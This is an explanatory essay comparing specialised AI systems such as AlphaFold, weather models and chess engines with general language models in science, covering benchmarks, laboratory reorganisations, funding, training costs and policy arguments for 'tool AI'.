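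It also isn't much evidence about general-purpose models, since the losers were people and other weather models. There seems to be no published test of a language model forecasting a hurricane from raw atmospheric measurements. One obstacle is the amount of data. GraphCast describes the atmosphere with 227 quantities at each of about a million points, or some 236 million numbers. At one token per number, about 1,300 such snapshots would be as long as all the text GPT-3 processed in training.

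The closest thing to a general model in this field is probably Microsoft's Aurora, which Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*. They trained it on a wide range of weather and climate data, then adapted it to air pollution, ocean waves and cyclone tracks. Like AlphaFold 3, it covers several related tasks with one kind of data. A language model can run Aurora or explain its forecast, but the forecast still comes from a specialised system.

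### Chess engines and language models

In chess, specialised programs are still well ahead of general models. When Kaggle, Google's site for data-science competitions, held a chess tournament for eight general models in August 2025, OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0 against xAI's Grok 4. But some of the models lost games by repeatedly proposing illegal moves, which chess engines don't do. The best general models of late 2026 are probably much stronger, though there is no sign that any of them can beat the chess engine Stockfish without help.

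A fairly small transformer can play chess very well if it is trained on nothing else, so the architecture itself isn't what holds language models back. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on 10 million games. It had 270 million parameters, and GPT-3 had more than 600 times as many. The model reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people online, which is grandmaster level, without looking ahead at all. However, its training depended on the Stockfish chess engine's evaluations of the possible moves.

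Chess also shows that plenty of text isn't enough to make a language model a top player. People have written about the game for centuries, and the web contains millions of games in a notation that a language model can read. A model trained on all this can discuss openings sensibly. But to play at the top level, a program has to avoid small tactical mistakes on every move. Engines such as Stockfish do this by checking tens of millions of positions a second, far more than a language model can check by reasoning in words.

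A general model with a computer can easily get round this by running Stockfish or writing its own chess engine. With Stockfish, the specialised program would choose the moves, just as specialised models did most of the designing for Claude. Writing an engine would be closer to what GPT-6.2 did with proteins, since the model would supply the knowledge of how to search and a fast, narrow program would do the searching. Whether that is a win for general systems depends on which part you count, and whoever sets the rules for such contests should decide that in advance.

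### ARC-AGI-3: games nobody has practised

A specialised program needs to know its game in advance. ARC-AGI-3, the latest in Chollet's series of benchmarks, tests programs on unfamiliar games. They get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The benchmark measures whether a program finishes and how many actions it takes compared with people. This is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence as the efficient learning of new skills. AlphaZero would do very badly on it, because it needed millions of practice games to learn.

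When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, people could solve all of its games, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. Later that year, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9%. Greg Kamradt of the foundation said that the model had used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

The score depends heavily on the harness. In November, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted for OpenAI's models but 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard harness. The standard scores are a better guide to how well a model copes with a new situation by itself, though the adapted score may be more useful for judging what a company can build with it.

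Even 70.3% is a very large improvement in eight months, and it came from general models rather than from a new AlphaZero. We don't know how much of it came from training on similar games. Once a benchmark is public, developers can study its style and invent games like it for their models to train on. This would still be very different from AlphaZero's training, because the model has to play each new game without having trained on it, but the games would be more familiar than they were in March.

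This result is consistent with the Kaggle tournament, because chess rewards very deep practice at one game, while ARC-AGI-3 rewards learning a simple game quickly. People, too, are much worse than chess engines at chess but much better at learning a new game.

### What keeps a specialised system ahead

The quality of the verifier doesn't determine whether specialised or general systems lead. The table adds mathematics for comparison.

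| Task | Current leader | What it mainly learns from | How to check an answer | Does the same task recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | General models | Text, code and checked exercises | Proof checker, within minutes | Rarely |
| Unfamiliar games | General models | Broad training and a few attempts | The game, at once | No |
| Designing binders | General models running specialised ones | Text, sequences and structures | Laboratory, in weeks | The stages do, the targets vary |
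| Predicting protein structures | Specialised systems | Sequences and measured structures | Laboratory, often in months | Millions of times |
| Forecasting hurricanes | Specialised systems | Records of past weather | Waiting a few days | Several times a day |
| Chess | Specialised systems | Self-play | The rules, at once | On every move |

Specialised systems lead in chess and general models lead in mathematics, although both fields have fast, reliable ways to check results. Such checks help either kind of system improve quickly through practice, so they give no particular advantage to specialised ones.

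The type of data better predicts whether a specialised or general system leads. A language model is trained on almost everything people have written about mathematics, whereas most of what a weather forecaster needs is in measurements that nobody would write out in words. Chess is an exception, because specialised systems lead even though the games are available as text. OpenAI's results on proteins may be another, if the scores hold up on structures too new to have been in the model's training data.

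Repetition fits all six cases. If people need the same kind of answer millions of times, in the same form, it makes sense to build a system that does nothing else. Suppose a specialised system costs F to build and s for each answer, and a general model that is equally accurate costs g for each answer. The specialised system is cheaper overall once the number of answers n is large enough:

n > F / (g − s)

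With invented figures of $1 million for F, $10 for g and 1 cent for s, that happens after about 100,000 answers. DeepMind has used AlphaFold to predict around 200 million structures, so even a very expensive system would have been worth building. For an Erdős problem, by contrast, n is one. Repetition can also make the narrow system more accurate, because every past case has the same form and can serve as a training example.

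This explanation was fitted to six cases after their results were known, so it deserves some suspicion. The cost argument also assumes that g stays high. Prices for a given level of ability have been falling fast, as they did for formal proofs, and each fall raises the number of answers needed to justify a specialised system. General models also lead in programming, even though people make many similar requests, perhaps because those requests vary more than weather forecasts do, or because there is so much code to learn from.

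Binder design suggests how general and specialised systems could both remain useful. Each target is new, so someone has to read the literature, choose where the binder should attach and decide which tool to try next. A general model can now do much of this work. But every project also needs thousands of structure predictions, all in the same form. Even if a future GPT could match IsoDDE at those predictions, a laboratory might still prefer the smaller network because it would need less computation to run them.

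## Where laboratories put people and money, and the case for choosing specialised systems

Google DeepMind became known for systems that each did one job very well, but it no longer organises its scientists mainly around such jobs. In the summer of 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had dissolved the AlphaFold team. Companies choose projects for many reasons besides scientific promise, so this does not by itself show that DeepMind now considers general models the better way to do science. Investors also put billions of dollars into specialised systems that year.

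### The end of the AlphaFold team

Most of the researchers who wrote the original AlphaFold papers moved to other work inside Google over about a year, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, which summarises the newspaper's report. Some joined projects built around Gemini, while others went into enzyme design, nuclear fusion or genomics, or moved to Isomorphic Labs. Nearly a quarter of the papers' full-time DeepMind authors left the company. Kohli told the newspaper that DeepMind had spent nine years giving every project a concrete goal, and that "the strategy has evolved". The laboratory now also builds Gemini systems to help scientists and, eventually, to automate parts of their work.

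John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, announced in June that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic, and both companies confirmed the move, according to The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. Two AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, are joining him. Google had moved Jumper and Adler to "Code Strike", a team trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in AI programming, so Jumper had switched from proteins to programming before the announcement.

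On 5 August, Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. He told staff he would spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, wrote that his main concern was delivering the planned Gemini models, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

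### Gemini for Science

In May 2026, Google grouped several of its research agents under the name Gemini for Science. *A New Era of Discovery* (Matias, 2026) describes one in which several agents built on Gemini propose hypotheses, debate them and rank them in a tournament. Another searches the scientific literature. A third, Computational Discovery, takes a well-defined problem and a scoring method from the scientist, then writes and tests thousands of versions of a program. One of the two systems behind it uses tree search to decide which versions to develop.

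Computational Discovery therefore still works on targeted problems, but scientists outside Google can now choose the problems, and it uses the same general model for each one.

Gemini for Science also uses specialised systems. One of its bundles lets agents draw on more than 30 databases and tools, including AlphaFold's predictions and AlphaGenome, a DeepMind model that predicts the effects of changes in DNA. Quartz reports that in Google's own tests, using the bundle cut the analysis of a rare genetic disease from hours to minutes.

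General models can also help create specialised ones. Forecasters had too few records of flash floods in cities to train a good prediction system. Google had Gemini read 20 years of news reports and extract 2.6 million flood records, then trained forecasting models on them. Google also showed a group of programming agents implementing the AlphaZero paper and building a competitive Go program through self-play, though Matias doesn't say how strong the program was. If agents can build narrow systems on request, a laboratory has less need to keep a permanent team for each problem.

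### Money for specialised systems

In November 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised $5 billion to develop IsoDDE and the drugs it designs. That brought the total from its three announced rounds to $7.7 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). The company reports good preclinical results, but none of its drugs has reached clinical trials. It also says it combines its prediction models with agents that reason about biology, so not all of the money goes to narrow systems.

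Google has also kept developing specialised systems. Matias reports that the company's weather model, WeatherNext, predicted five days ahead that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and hit Jamaica in October 2025, which allowed the country's forecasters to warn the public. Another system, AlphaGenome, covers the 98% of human DNA that doesn't code for proteins. Dubach (2026) reports in *Do Not Disturb My Circles* that when the biochemist Jennifer Doudna asked Hassabis whether AlphaGenome could guide gene editing, he said it was probably not good enough yet.

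### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is harder to place in this debate. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion in a seed round, a start-up's earliest financing, at a valuation of $5.1 billion. It wants to create a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience, according to Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026). *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that three of the new hires had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II at the level of the best humans.

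Silver is therefore betting on a method that succeeded in games, but he wants to build a system as general as any language model. He is also betting on scale. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, describes the company as "anti-LLM" but reports that it will train on the newest chips Google rents out. Investment in Ineffable suggests doubt about relying on human data, but not support for narrow systems.

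The valuation is also less informative than it looks. According to Huxiu's *分批次融资模式让AI初创公司估值虚高，员工期权价值受损* (2026), a Chinese republication of a Forbes article, the company had no product or revenue and raised the money in two parts. Sequoia Capital and others first invested $11 million, which valued the company at about $55 million before the investment. Roughly a month later, investors put in $1.1 billion at a valuation of $4 billion. The valuation had risen about 70-fold, and the company's chances of success can hardly have risen as much in that time. Some of the funds that pay such prices missed the chance to invest early in OpenAI or Anthropic and hope to find the next one.

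### What these choices prove

Moult gives the simplest explanation for the end of the AlphaFold team. DeepMind had reached the clear goal it set itself, so he found the decision "not surprising". Randolph also points out that researchers elsewhere had reproduced and extended much of the work. These points explain why DeepMind stopped, and they fit well with the moves into enzymes, fusion and genomics. They don't explain why other DeepMind researchers went to Gemini when, by Moult's own account, much about how proteins move and bind remained unsolved.

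Competition probably explains more of that. Code Strike existed to catch up with rivals, and Nolan reports that Google's next flagship model was months late. But a DeepMind spokesperson told Randolph that many of the researchers had moved more than a year earlier, so problems in the summer of 2026 can't be the whole reason. The competitive pressure began with ChatGPT. Dubach quotes Hassabis as saying in 2025 that, given the choice, he would have kept AI in the laboratory longer and "done more things like AlphaFold", which suggests he would have chosen differently on scientific grounds alone.

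Revenue also gives companies a reason to invest in general models. DeepMind gives AlphaFold's predictions away, so most of their value goes to other people, while Google can sell access to Gemini to almost any business. A company in this position might favour general models even if specialised systems did more for science per dollar.

Some investors are backing several approaches at once, because one success can pay for many failures. Sequoia Capital co-led both Isomorphic's $5 billion round and Ineffable's seed round. Alphabet develops Gemini, invests in Isomorphic, and is a founding investor in Discovery Loop, a company that Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean started in August to automate research. We therefore can't tell from the size of any single investment which approach these investors believe in.

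A laboratory's choice is better evidence when it follows a direct comparison. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports one by OpenAI for programming contests. The company's general model o3 scored higher than o1-ioi, a version of o1 specialised for the International Olympiad in Informatics. DeepMind hasn't published a similar comparison to explain its reorganisation. The reorganisation is good evidence of the work DeepMind wants to do next, but little evidence of what produced the progress of the past ten years.

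### What AlphaFold cost to train

Dubach thinks the industry is wasting its money on chatbots, and supports this by putting AlphaFold 2's training cost at under $1 million. But his own figures, 128 processor cores running for 11 days at $32 an hour each, come to about $1.08 million. The $32 also appears to be Google's hourly price for 32 cores rather than one. At $1 an hour per core, the training would have cost about $34,000.

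A comparison with an earlier system also suggests that AlphaFold cost little to train. AlphaFold's 128 cores could have done at most about 7 × 10²¹ operations in 11 days. Google used almost the same number to train its 2016 translation system, GNMT, and Epoch AI estimates that this cost $200,000. Google trained GNMT on older, less efficient chips, so AlphaFold should have cost less.

Epoch AI estimates that the most advanced general models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and that spending on large models grows 2.4-fold each year. A leading general model therefore costs at least a hundred times, and probably thousands of times, as much to train as AlphaFold 2 did. The gap is much smaller within biology, where Epoch AI finds that the largest protein language models use about ten times as much computation as specialised systems like AlphaFold.

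But the final training run was a small part of what AlphaFold cost. DeepMind also paid for a large team and several years of failed designs. Epoch AI estimates that research staff account for 29% to 49% of development costs even for the largest general models, and staff must have accounted for a far higher share of AlphaFold's costs because its computing was so cheap.

The training data cost even more, but DeepMind didn't have to pay for it because biologists had already produced it, mostly with public money. If each of the roughly 150,000 measured structures had cost $100,000, which is below Kohli's figure for the expensive ones, the whole archive would have cost $15 billion. A laboratory that wanted to repeat AlphaFold's success in a field without such an archive would have to spend far more than DeepMind did.

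Comparing training costs can't show whether a specialised or a general system was better value, because a general model's cost is spread over programming, translation and thousands of other uses.

### Proposals to do without general AI

Some writers ask which kind of system people should build, regardless of what laboratories prefer. They worry that people could lose control of a general system that is more capable than humans and can act on its own. They also think society could get most of the benefits of AI without that risk.

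Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the most detailed case for specialised systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that very advanced AI could be a large collection of services rather than a single agent pursuing its own goals. Each service would perform a limited task, such as translating a document or checking a design, with limited time and resources. Together, the services could do everything a superintelligent agent could, including developing new services. AI would therefore still speed up its own progress, but people would decide which services to build and use.

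Drexler's services can learn many subjects. A translation system may need broad knowledge of the world, and he saw no reason why this knowledge should give it goals beyond translating the text. A language model that answers one request and stops fits his proposal fairly well. So do Google's agents that built a Go program, as long as someone asked for the program and decided how to use it.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy. AlphaFold is extremely capable at one task but has little generality or autonomy, and a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. Aguirre would let companies build systems like these. He would make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties,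 and would ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations.

That limit is more than 100,000 times the most computation AlphaFold 2 could have used, so it would affect almost no specialised science. But it is about 3,000 times what GPT-3 used, so it would permit some very capable general models. As training methods improved, developers could build increasingly capable models below the limit, and regulators would have to keep lowering it. A limit on computation is practical to enforce, but it is only a very rough measure of generality.

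Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the same institute, argues in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that "tool AI", which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them reach specific goals, can provide almost everything people want from AI. AlphaFold is one of his main examples, and it does show how much good a specialised system can do. His broader claim is harder to support, because few fields have AlphaFold's combination of a clear goal and a huge archive of data. Tegmark's definition also requires that people can control the AI, but not that it be narrow, so a general model would count as tool AI if developers found a reliable way to control it.

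### Why tools may turn into agents

The best-known reply, Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), came several years before these proposals. Part of his argument is economic. A system that only gives advice has to wait for a person to read the advice and act on it, so a company that lets its AI act directly will work faster and at lower cost. Competition then pushes other companies to do the same.

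He also argued that choosing actions makes a system better at the task itself, because it can decide which data to collect, which calculations to spend more time on and which experiment to run next. AlphaGo Zero, which was far weaker without its search, is a good example from games. A more recent example is Claude's work on binders, in which Claude made the scientific decisions itself.

This is a strong argument against relying on AI that only gives advice, but a weaker one against specialised systems. AlphaGo Zero chose what to examine, yet it could only play Go. A laboratory could let a narrow system plan and run chemistry experiments without teaching it about politics or computer security. It is unclear whether such a system could keep up with a general agent doing the same work, and binder design suggests that the general agent would be better at choosing tools and reading the literature.

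Branwen was also predicting what companies will do, which doesn't settle what governments should allow. DeepMind has the best record in specialised science, but it recently moved people into building agents because its rivals were ahead, which fits his prediction well. Aguirre could accept all of this and say it is why he wants laws instead of voluntary restraint. The main question is then whether the leading countries could agree on such laws and check that others obeyed them, and AlphaFold is not evidence either way.

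### Waiting for general AI

Hassabis objects for a different reason. He argues that limitless clean energy, or solving diseases we don't yet understand, will require general systems that connect subjects and suggest new hypotheses. He points to Google's AI co-scientist, which analysed decades of papers and reached the same hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that researchers at Imperial College London had spent years developing and testing. OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem, which connected two distant fields, is probably better evidence, because nobody had found the answer before.

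These examples make it plausible that society would lose something by giving up general models. They don't show that solving energy or disease requires such models, since no kind of AI has solved either. Drexler could also reply that suggesting connections between fields is a limited task, which a broadly trained system could do without acting on its own.

In *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, Channing and Ghosh (2025) argue that waiting for AGI to solve scientific problems is counterproductive because it delays advances that are possible with current methods, devalues human experts, and overlooks how much of science consists of checking and understanding results. They wrote that there was little evidence AGI was imminent, and that attempts to build "AI scientists" had produced results ranging from disappointing to harmful. The proofs of 2026 have made that judgement out of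 date for mathematics. The point about delay has held up better, since biologists who had waited for a general model instead of using AlphaFold would have lost several years and would still be waiting for accurate structures.

Channing and Ghosh also cite a transformer that predicted the paths of planets accurately but had learned the wrong forces. They present this as a limitation of general-purpose models. But the model was accurate at the task its trainers had tuned it for, so the example is better read as a warning that good predictions don't prove understanding, in specialised systems as well as general-purpose ones.

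They also criticise some narrow work, complaining that academic careers reward scientists for spreading their effort over hundreds of small applications. They would rather see people work together on computational problems that many fields share, such as solving the equations that describe fluids, heat and climate. CASP is their model, because it gave a whole field one well-defined problem and a consistent way to measure progress. Their proposal is close to Kohli's idea of root-node problems, though they give more credit to the contest and less to the laboratory that won it.

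Data may be the larger obstacle. A typical study of cancer genetics, they write, might measure 10,000 genes in only 100 patients. In one project, researchers spent 329.5 hours reconciling nine files from a cancer-imaging archive, and found only 41 fields that appeared in three or more of them. A general model could probably do much of that reconciling now, and Google's flood records show that it can sometimes produce a new dataset. But that worked because journalists had already written about the floods, whereas the measurements missing from cancer research still have to be made. Anyone who wants more systems like AlphaFold will probably have to pay for more archives like the Protein Data Bank, and the archives are likely to cost far more than training the networks.
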